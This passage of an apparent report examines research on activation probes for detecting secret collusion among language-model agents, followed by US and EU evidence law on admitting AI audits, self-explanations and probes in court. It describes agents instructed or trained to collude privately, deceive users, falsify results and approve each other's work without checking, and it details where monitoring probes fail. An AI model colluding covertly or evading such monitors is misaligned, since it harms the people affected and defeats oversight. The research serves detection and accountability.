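Mohsin and Rahman ran that comparison in November in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026). They reused the fifty committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all played by one small open model, Qwen3-14B. Some agents received the collusion instruction and an invitation to coordinate in private. Others received the same text plus a note that they had decided not to go along with it, and nearly all of them refused in the private channel.

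A probe trained by the NARCBench recipe could not tell the colluders from these refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, about what guessing would give. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of agents with no special instruction. Separating colluders from uninstructed agents hardly requires activations. A simple classifier that used only message length, speaking order, number of messages and group size did so with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was 0.54.

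Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, with refusers among the innocent examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. However, the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence, the note about refusing, which the probe might have detected. So they deleted the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context, ran the same public messages through the model again, and applied the same probe. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

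The edited context was unlike anything in the probe's training data, which could explain part of the fall. The fall was smaller in the other three tests, where the probe kept an AUROC of 0.75 on a code review task and of 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models. The instruction seems to supply most of the signal, but 0.61 is the lowest of the four results.

Another check used colluders that had received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The better probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of runs in which the colluders acted. An investigator who took such a flag as proof of participation would often accuse an agent that had only received the instruction.

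### Looking for the decision itself

To look for a signal of the decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction and told them they could choose whether to go along. An agent counted as joining if it agreed in private or voted for the target, so "decision" here refers only to conduct. By this measure, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. All of them had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate the two groups could not rely on the instruction.

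This probe separated clear joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98 in scenarios not used in its training. But each agent's context included its own private messages agreeing or refusing to join, and an investigator who had those messages could read them instead of using the probe. In a harder test on the original colluders and refusers, with the instruction and private messages deleted, the probe's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the probe trained on instructed agents.

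That is weak evidence of a decision signal. The score was 0.62 under a looser definition of joining, based only on votes. After the deletion, the two groups differ only in what they wrote in public, so the probe may be responding to a colluder's arguments for the target rather than to anything the agent left unsaid.

Mohsin and Rahman also removed the instruction by training the goal into the model's weights. They trained one copy of the model on replies by colluders who had acted on the instruction, with that instruction deleted, and another on replies by agents who had coordinated honestly. Both copies then received the same honest prompt. In a pilot, the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time and the second never did. The probe trained on instructed agents distinguished the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, so it must respond to something besides the text of an instruction.

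A copy that acts on its goal 96% of the time provides almost no cases of having the goal and declining to act on it, so the score of 0.995 can't show whether the probe detects the goal or the decision to act on it. The probe trained on free choices, which is more likely to detect a decision, scored 0.93. It scored only 0.67, with a 95% interval that included chance, on the 133 messages that the first copy wrote before any colluder had argued for the target in public or in private. The colluders' replies may also have left some other trace in the weights, such as a writing style.

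Each comparison therefore leaves at least one other explanation:

| Groups compared | What else could separate them |
|---|---|
| Instructed colluders and uninstructed agents | The instruction |
| Colluders and refusers, with the full context | The note about refusing |
| Colluders and refusers, with the instruction and private messages deleted | The wording of their public messages |
| Agents that freely joined and agents that freely refused | Their private replies, or whatever made joining more likely in some scenarios |
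| A copy with the goal in its weights and an honestly trained copy | The goal itself, or a trace of the training replies |

An experimenter can randomly assign an instruction but not a decision, because any text that forces the decision is another instruction. Mohsin and Rahman therefore draw conclusions only where several comparisons agree. They think the probes mostly detect an active goal that the agent has not refused, and that the decision to act makes up a smaller part of the signal. An ablation supports this interpretation. Removing the probe's direction from colluders' activations cut their success rate from 41% to 26%, while removing a random direction did not lower it. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude.

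### Words a colluder is disposed to say

Another study from November 2026 tried to find out what colluders' activations contain, in words. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, used a technique that Wes Gurnee and colleagues had introduced earlier in the year. It estimates which words a model is disposed to say, now or later, from the activations at a middle layer:

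word scores = W · norm(J h)

Here h is the list of activations. J is a table, averaged over many prompts, of how a small change in each activation at that layer changes the activations at the last layer. The function norm rescales the result, and W is the model's own table for turning last-layer activations into a score for each token. The J-space is named after J, the Jacobian.

Molinari and Bettineschi ran the NARCBench committees with a large open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Just before each colluder replied, they listed the ten highest-scoring words at each of twenty layers and looked for words from three groups. For comparison, they replaced the colluder's system prompt with an honest member's and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

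| Words found before the reply | Colluders (of 100) | Same agents with honest instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, concealment or remorse | 86 | 33 |
| Remorse | 51 | 3 |
| Concealment | 14 | 1 |

The paper's headline figure is the 86%, but only 14% of colluders had a concealment word. The concealment group contains only "unflagged", "unauthorized" and a Chinese expression for "without", while "secretly" and "hidden" are in the misrepresentation group. That group also includes "wrong", "bias" and "incorrect", which any committee might use when discussing disputed evidence. This may be why a third of the honest agents had a word from one of the groups.

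The remorse words include "apologies", "regret" and the Chinese for "sorry". They are hard to interpret because language models often begin a refusal by apologising, so a model disposed to say "sorry" just before it replies might be close to refusing the instruction. If so, the sign that best separates colluders from honest agents would be evidence that the colluders were reluctant to collude.

The study doesn't meet the controls that Mohsin and Rahman proposed. Its comparison uses a different instruction, so any difference could come from having read the original one. Some NARCBench instructions tell the agent to fabricate details and hide the real motive, and a model could represent "misleading" simply because it understood them. The study included no agents that refused their instructions and no cases where agents chose freely. The researchers also picked words that were unusually common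 in the colluders' lists, then counted them in the same colluders' lists, which exaggerates the gap. They could have picked the words from half of the scenarios and counted them in the other half.

The position just before the reply may be a poor place to look for a decision. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on cases in which Llama 3.1 70B deceived users without being instructed to. The probes had an AUROC of only 0.60 at the last token before the reply, but reached 0.98 during the reply. If uninstructed deception is so hard to detect before the reply, a strong signal there probably comes in large part from the instruction. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one model and a different technique.

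Molinari and Bettineschi also found that in 35 of 50 collusion runs, both colluders had a word from the three groups that neither honest member had, compared with 4 of 50 control runs for any pair. The colluders had also received the same secret instruction, and a pair that received it and refused might share the same words. The overlap may therefore not show an agreement, even though evidence linking two agents seems closer to showing one than a high score for a single agent does. If Alder and Birch bought the same prompt template from a vendor, their models could look like a colluding pair for that reason alone.

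One experiment in the study has a good causal control. In a card game, one agent signalled the state of the deck to a partner through ordinary conversation. After the researchers swapped the partner's internal representations of "hot" and "negative", it read 57% of negative signals as hot, up from 2%. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. The partner evidently used those representations to interpret the signal, which is different from deciding to act on it.

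### How often a flag is right

Even a probe that responds to decisions would produce many wrong accusations if collusion were rare. The best version of Mohsin and Rahman's free-choice probe caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote, with false alarms in 1% of other runs. Suppose an authority applies a probe with those rates to 10,000 records of pricing agents, and one in 100 involves collusion:

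| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 45 | 55 |
| No collusion | 99 | 9,801 |

Of the 144 flagged records, 45 involve collusion, so about 31% of flags are correct. A flag raises the probability of collusion from 1% to 31%, which could justify a closer look at the record. The absence of a flag offers little reassurance, since it lowers the probability only from 1% to about 0.6%. If one record in ten involved collusion, perhaps because the authority examined only markets with unexplained price rises, 83% of flags would be correct.

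A high AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents, but the probe caught only 18.9% of cases when its threshold was set for a 1% false-alarm rate. If falsification occurred 1% of the time, about 16% of the probe's flags would be correct.

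The false alarm rate may also change outside the laboratory. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe for instructed collusion from committees to code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5%. Moving it from code review to committees produced 4%. If the authority's rate were really 4% and detection stayed at 45%, about 10% of flags would be correct.

All these detection rates for collusion come from agents that were told or invited to collude, but pricing agents may reach high prices without being told or invited to. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on agents that, without being told to, approved each other's work without properly checking it. AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.73 depending on how they combined the scores. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on episodes from the same source.

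### Receiving a proposal and accepting it

American competition law makes a similar distinction. An estate agent who heard the announcement at the dinner in *Foley* and went on charging 6% would have received a proposal without joining a conspiracy. A probe that detects the instruction is, at best, evidence that the proposal arrived. An investigator who has Alder's logs can already read the message from Birch's agent in plain text, so such a probe is more useful when nobody can see the instruction, for instance because someone trained the goal into the model.

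Once it is clear that the proposal arrived, the right comparison is with agents that received one and refused. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally likely that Alder's model accepted or refused, and the rebuilt detector flags the model. The detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, a likelihood ratio of 1.04, so the probability that the model accepted rises from 50% to 51%. An expert who instead used the 19% rate for uninstructed agents would get a ratio of 4.6 and tell the court that the probability is 82%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the second comparison tests whether the model received a proposal, which nobody disputes.

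Receipt matters more in European law. Under Article 101, as interpreted in *Eturas*, a court may presume that a travel agency took part if it knew of the message about discounts and did not distance itself. The Court of Justice was concerned with what the agencies knew, and a model can process a message that its owner never sees. A sign that Alder's model had processed Birch's proposal would therefore not by itself show that Alder knew of it.

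The investigator could test for acceptance by giving Alder's model the context containing the proposal several hundred times and sorting the runs by whether the model agreed or refused. If it did both, the runs provide the comparison that NARCBench lacked, between agreement and refusal by the same model given the same proposal. The investigator could then check whether a probe separates the agreements from the refusals after the proposal and the model's reply are deleted, and how often it flags the refusals.

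In many cases the model's conduct would answer the question without a probe. A reply of "agreed", followed by a rise from £24 to £26 the next night, is better evidence of acceptance than any score in this research. A decision signal would be most valuable if the model had sent no reply and kept its existing price of £26. Mohsin and Rahman identified joiners by their private messages and votes, so their results can't show whether a probe would detect an acceptance that appeared in neither.

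## Putting the findings before a court

Suppose the investigation leads to two lawsuits in American federal courts, one over the price of the bicycle light and one by a woman whom Alder's hiring model rejected. The lawyers have four exhibits: the log for 14 June, the pricing model's statement that it charged £26 because of Birch, the matched-pair test of the hiring model, and a probe that detects an applicant's sex in that model's activations. The judge decides whether the jury may see each exhibit (its admissibility). The jury then decides how much each admitted exhibit proves (its weight), which may be almost nothing.

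### The federal rules

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an exhibit is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. All four exhibits would probably meet this standard. But Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value, and a machine's fluent explanation could mislead jurors.

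To authenticate an exhibit under Rule 901, a party must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the exhibit is what the party says it is. The hearsay rule generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that their contents are true, partly because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made them.

Under Rule 702, expert testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to check this themselves. It suggested considering whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong results, what standards control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

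Judges have not always done this checking. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, says that many courts treated the requirements of Rule 702 as questions of how much weight to give the testimony, and left them to the jury. The committee, which Furman chairs and which drafts the federal evidence rules, responded with an amendment in 2023. Rule 702 now states that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement.

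### The log and the self-explanation

The log is the easiest exhibit to admit. The £26 price is the conduct in dispute, not an assertion about something else, so it raises no hearsay problem. An employee can authenticate the log by testifying about how the system records prices, or a qualified person can certify it under Rule 902(13), which covers records generated by an electronic process.

A vague certificate may not be enough to get records admitted. In *United States v. Gogic*, a 2025 drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from an encrypted phone network. Their only evidence of how the police had created the files was a certificate stating in general terms that the data came from an electronic storage medium. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without more evidence of their accuracy (Advisory Committee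 on Evidence Rules, 2026).

If the other side claims that someone fabricated the log, the dispute will mostly be about the file's history. The committee is working on a draft rule for evidence that AI may have fabricated, and its reporter has proposed eight warning signs. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that at most two of them describe anything a person could see or hear in the item. The rest concern matters such as timestamps, missing originals and gaps in custody. A plain-text log offers even less to see, so an investigator who copied it directly from the server and recorded how and when will be in a much stronger position.

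The log also contains text that people wrote. The owner's instruction to avoid price wars is an order rather than an assertion, and in any case a party's own statement isn't hearsay when the other side offers it against that party. A news article in the prompt saying that Birch plans to hold its price would be hearsay if the plaintiff used it to prove Birch's plans, but not if the plaintiff used it only to show what the model had received.

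The self-explanation is harder because it contains a causal claim that the plaintiff wants the jury to believe. It probably isn't hearsay either, since the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts. Furman reaches the same conclusion on the ground that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

An explanation that avoids the hearsay rule can still be unreliable. If the model isn't a witness, its explanation is the output of a process, and the plaintiff should have to show that this process usually produces true explanations. For an ordinary pricing model, the experiments on self-explanation provide little evidence of that, so a judge could exclude the explanation under Rule 403.

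The plaintiff might do better to offer the model's explanation for another purpose. If Alder's owner received the explanation in March and kept using the model, it helps to show that the owner had been warned, whether or not it was accurate. If the owner forwarded it to a customer as the reason for the price, the owner has arguably adopted it as Alder's own statement. Neither use makes the explanation good evidence of what caused the £26.

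### The matched-pair test and the probe

An expert will have to present the other two exhibits. The matched-pair test fits the *Daubert* factors well because researchers have used the method for decades, the statistics are standard, and the other side can repeat the test. Any serious dispute will be about whether the auditor applied it reliably. If the expert tested a later version of the hiring model or used an invented job advertisement, the judge may exclude the exhibit even though the method is sound. A judge is more likely to leave smaller flaws, such as a slightly unrepresentative sample, to the jury.

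Even if the probe is accurate, it may not support the opinion that the applicant's lawyer wants. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. Here the data show that the activations contain information about sex, but the opinion would be that the model rejected the applicant because of sex.

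A law review article excerpted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes an image classifier that reliably distinguished huskies from wolves, but did so by checking for snow in the background. A probe's accuracy can mislead in the same way. The ablation experiment, which nearly closed the gap between men and women, is a much better basis for testimony because it tests whether the model uses the information. An expert who has that result hardly needs the probe's accuracy figure, except to explain where the direction came from.

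### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 regulates expert witnesses, so it may not apply if a party offers a model's output through somebody who only typed the question. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman who suspected mail theft had mailed herself an Apple AirTag tracker and followed it to the defendant's home. The defendant objected that she couldn't explain how it worked. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted her testimony, which described a successful test run, under the low standard for authentication. That seems reasonable for a tracker she had tested, but it would be much less so for a model's account of its own motives, which a quick trial run can't verify.

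The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules counted 59 public comments on the rule. Three supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

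Others thought the rule premature. One witness testified to having searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that parties already offer AI evidence this way, especially in criminal cases. A search of published decisions would miss many such cases, because judges rarely write opinions about exhibits they admit without objection.

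Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to put it forward. The revised version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) lists Evidence Rules 104 and 902, but not 707, among the proposals open for comment until 15 February 2027. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. A lawyer can cite the draft only as a guide to how a careful judge might think.

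The revised draft is a useful guide. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. According to its accompanying note, a judge should usually find the process unreliable if nobody can explain it, but an expert can overcome this by describing how the system was trained and citing, for example, validation studies with low error rates.

Legal scholars disagree about whether testing can replace explanation. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, whose article is in the committee's materials, argue that a judge must be able to trace how a system reached a specific conclusion, which would exclude most evidence from neural networks. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept good independent testing instead. They borrow a question from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather fly in an aircraft that has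 never flown but has a detailed explanation of its safety, or in one that has completed 100 safe flights.

Testing is a better standard than explanation for language models, because a full explanation of the network is unavailable and a partial one can be convincing and wrong. But a method's success under one set of conditions is weak evidence that it will work under very different ones. If an expert has validated a method only on models with a bias that researchers planted, the judge should ask why it would work on a bias that Alder's model learned during ordinary training.

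### Experts who relied on a model

Several recent decisions concern experts who used AI in their own work. In *Matter of Weber* (October 2024), a trust dispute in a New York court, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a calculation of damages. He couldn't remember his prompt, identify Copilot's sources or explain how it worked. The judge entered the same question on several computers and got a different figure each time. The judge found no evidence in the record that Copilot was reliable, and found that the expert's calculations were not trustworthy. The judge also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

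The answers in *Weber* differed by only about 0.3%, which might not matter in a rough check. The bigger problem was that nobody could reconstruct what the expert had asked. The judge also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it replied that experts should verify them. The advice was sensible, but it was still a self-explanation, and the judge's repeated runs were much better evidence about Copilot than that reply.

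In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had relied on two commercial tools for valuing patents. He couldn't explain how one of them calculated its scores. He understood the other, which its seller described as powered by AI, but he had given equal weight to all its inputs without a reason. The expert therefore had to justify how he applied a tool as well as understand how it worked.

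In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), by contrast, the judge allowed testimony from an engineer who had asked ChatGPT to confirm his opinion. The engineer had already concluded that a splitting maul, a tool for chopping wood, had a defective design, and the judge saw "little risk" that using ChatGPT had affected his method. But in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert's declaration because AI had introduced citations to sources that didn't exist.

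Even if a judge admits the testimony, an expert's use of AI can hurt them with the jury. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a 2026 lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help write his report. An auditor who uses a language model to classify reasoning traces should check a sample by hand before testifying and expect questions about the model's prompts and error rate.

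These decisions suggest that judges will want to know how a model produced an output and whether anyone can reproduce it. None of them settles how much weight a court should give a model's account of its own conduct.

### European duties to explain

In Europe, a rejected applicant may be able to demand an explanation before suing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people who face certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the personal data to reach the result.

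The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Because the duty concerns what the company actually applied, a model's invented reasons shouldn't satisfy it. But an accurate explanation can still omit the cause that matters. Suppose Alder truthfully tells a woman with three years' experience that its model would have accepted her with five. This resembles the kind of explanation the Court suggested. The model might also have accepted her with three years' experience and a man's name. If Alder never tested this, it wouldn't know. Any decision has many such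 counterfactuals, and the company chooses which ones to investigate, so the applicant should ask specifically what the model would have decided if her sex alone had been different.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand an explanation when a company bases a decision about them on output from certain high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit. The decision must significantly affect them in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the explanation must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Alder could reply that the model ranked the applications, a manager read the top ten, and experience counted most. That would describe the procedure but not show why the model ranked this woman eleventh.

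The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The EU has since moved to postpone the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may formally apply already, but the rule that defines high-risk systems is in the postponed chapter. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 can expect an argument about whether it applies yet. Neither right helps with the bicycle light, because a price that every customer pays isn't a decision about a particular person.

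An explanation that Alder gives under these rules can later be used as evidence in court. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a jury in a discrimination case may infer discrimination from an employer's false reason for its decision. The logic is that an employer who knows the real reason and gives another probably has something to hide. A false reason is much weaker evidence of discrimination if Alder's manager believed what the model had written and passed it on.

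### How far a finding should move the jury

A likelihood ratio is a way to express weight in numbers. Suppose the claim is that Birch's price contributed to the £26, and that the other evidence puts its probability at 20%. The model, when asked, names Birch's price as a cause. Suppose that a model like this one would do so in 90% of cases where the claim is true and 80% of cases where it is false, because it tends to agree with whatever the question suggests. A counterfactual test also comes out positive, and it does so in 90% of true cases and 5% of false ones. The calculation is

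odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. All the numbers here are invented.

| Evidence | If the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model names Birch's price | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 0.28 | 22% |
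| The counterfactual test is positive | 90% | 5% | 18 | 4.5 | 82% |

The same result is easier to see with 1,000 cases like this one, with the claim true in 200 of them. The model would name Birch's price in 180 of the true cases and 640 of the false ones, so the claim would be true in 180 of the 820 cases where it named that price. The test would be positive in 180 of the true cases and only 40 of the false ones, so the claim would be true in 180 of the 220 cases with a positive test.

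The self-explanation is relevant under Rule 401 because it raises the probability that the model followed Birch by two percentage points, but it deserves almost no weight. If a lawyer tells the jury that the model "admitted" following Birch, and that models do so in 90% of true cases, the jury still needs to know how often models say the same thing when it is false.

People may also mistake the test's 5% false alarm rate for the chance that a positive result is wrong, which is 18% in this example. As with the collusion probes, that chance depends on the starting probability, which depends on evidence the auditor may never have seen, such as the owners' emails. An expert should therefore testify that the result is about 18 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and leave the final probability to the jury.

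Even the figure of 18 is uncertain. If it comes from a trial in which the test gave 5 false alarms in 100 innocent cases, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The ratio would then be between about 8 and 45, and the 82% could be anything from 67% to 92%. The ratio also applies only to the claim that was tested. Birch's public price would influence Alder's model in much the same way whether or not the owners had made an agreement, so the same test has a ratio close to 1 for the claim that they made one.

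### Findings that share a source

An expert with two positive tests can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the tests are independent, meaning that a false alarm in one does not make a false alarm in the other more likely. If two independent tests each have a ratio of 18, the product is 324, which would raise the probability from 20% to 99%.

Tests on the same model are rarely independent. Suppose the provider supplied the wrong version, and this version follows competitors' prices more closely than the one Alder used in June. A second test on it will probably repeat the first test's mistake. For two findings A and B, the combined ratio is

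LR(A and B) = LR(A) × P(B | A, claim true) / P(B | A, claim false)

where the last two terms are the chances of seeing B once A has appeared. If the second test confirms a correct positive 95% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, it adds a ratio of only 0.95 / 0.80, or 1.19. The probability rises from 82% to 84%, not to 99%.

Findings from different methods can have the same problem. Suppose Alder's prompt includes the sentence "Birch is holding at £26". The log records the sentence, the reasoning trace repeats it, the self-explanation cites it, and an activation oracle recovers it. A report could present these as four separate methods that all point to Birch, but each may show only that the sentence was in the prompt.

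Evidence from another source adds more. If Birch's records show that it held its price on the dates in Alder's log, the log is less likely to be wrong. An email in which Alder's owner discusses the model's tendency to follow Birch would still be evidence even if the provider had supplied the wrong version of the model.

### Attacking the report

Alder's lawyers will want to know whether the applicant's expert tested the system that rejected her, including any filters and human review. The expert can best answer by showing that the tested system reproduces the decisions in Alder's logs. The lawyers should also ask how many other factors the expert tried, and whether anyone wrote down the plan in advance.

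They can add that an average gap doesn't prove that this applicant lost an interview because of her sex. That is correct, and an expert who disputes it will lose credibility. It is better to concede the point and present the separate test of her own application, which passed more often with a man's name.

If Alder offers an audit that found no bias, the applicant's lawyer should ask whether the auditor planted known gaps to check that the test could detect them, who chose the inputs, and whether the model could have recognised the test.

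When the provider ran the audit, the strongest objection may be that the opposing party lacks access to the system. The note to the revised Rule 707 suggests considering whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated a system, and whether the opposing party can get access to it. If the provider reports that it found no trace of bias in the activations but won't let the applicant's expert examine them, the jury would have a result that only an interested party could check. A judge would then have good reason to exclude the result or order access.

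In the pricing case, Alder's best argument is that the experiments can't distinguish an agreement from lawful tacit collusion. The plaintiff should therefore use the simulated market only to show that demand and costs don't account for the rise to £26, which would make any messages between the owners more significant.

### What the report should disclose

Federal civil procedure already requires a retained expert's report to contain the expert's opinions and the basis for them, the data considered, the exhibits, and the expert's qualifications, recent testimony and pay. An audit of a language model needs more detail, because small differences in a prompt or version can change the result. The report should disclose:

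- the question that the audit answers, in words that the legal claim uses, and any related question that it doesn't answer
- the model version, full prompt, settings, filters and human review in the original system, and every way in which the tested system differed
- the access that the auditor had, item by item, and any requests that the company or provider refused
- where each record came from, who copied it and when, how the auditor checked that nobody had altered it, and what is missing
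- every test that the auditor ran, including those that found nothing, with the date of any prediction made beforehand
- the inputs, code and raw outputs, so that the other side's expert can repeat the tests
- the size of each effect, its margin of error, the number of independent cases behind it, and any correction for multiple tests
- the false alarm and detection rates of each method, and how closely the cases used to measure them resemble this one
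- which findings depend on the same model copy, data or assumption
- other explanations that the auditor considered, and which of them remain possible
- any AI tools that the auditor used, with the prompts, and any financial ties to the parties or the provider

Some of this material will include trade secrets or applicants' personal details. A judge can issue a protective order that limits access to the lawyers and experts, so confidentiality is seldom a good reason to leave it out. The expert in *Weber* had nothing to disclose because he had kept no record of his prompt.
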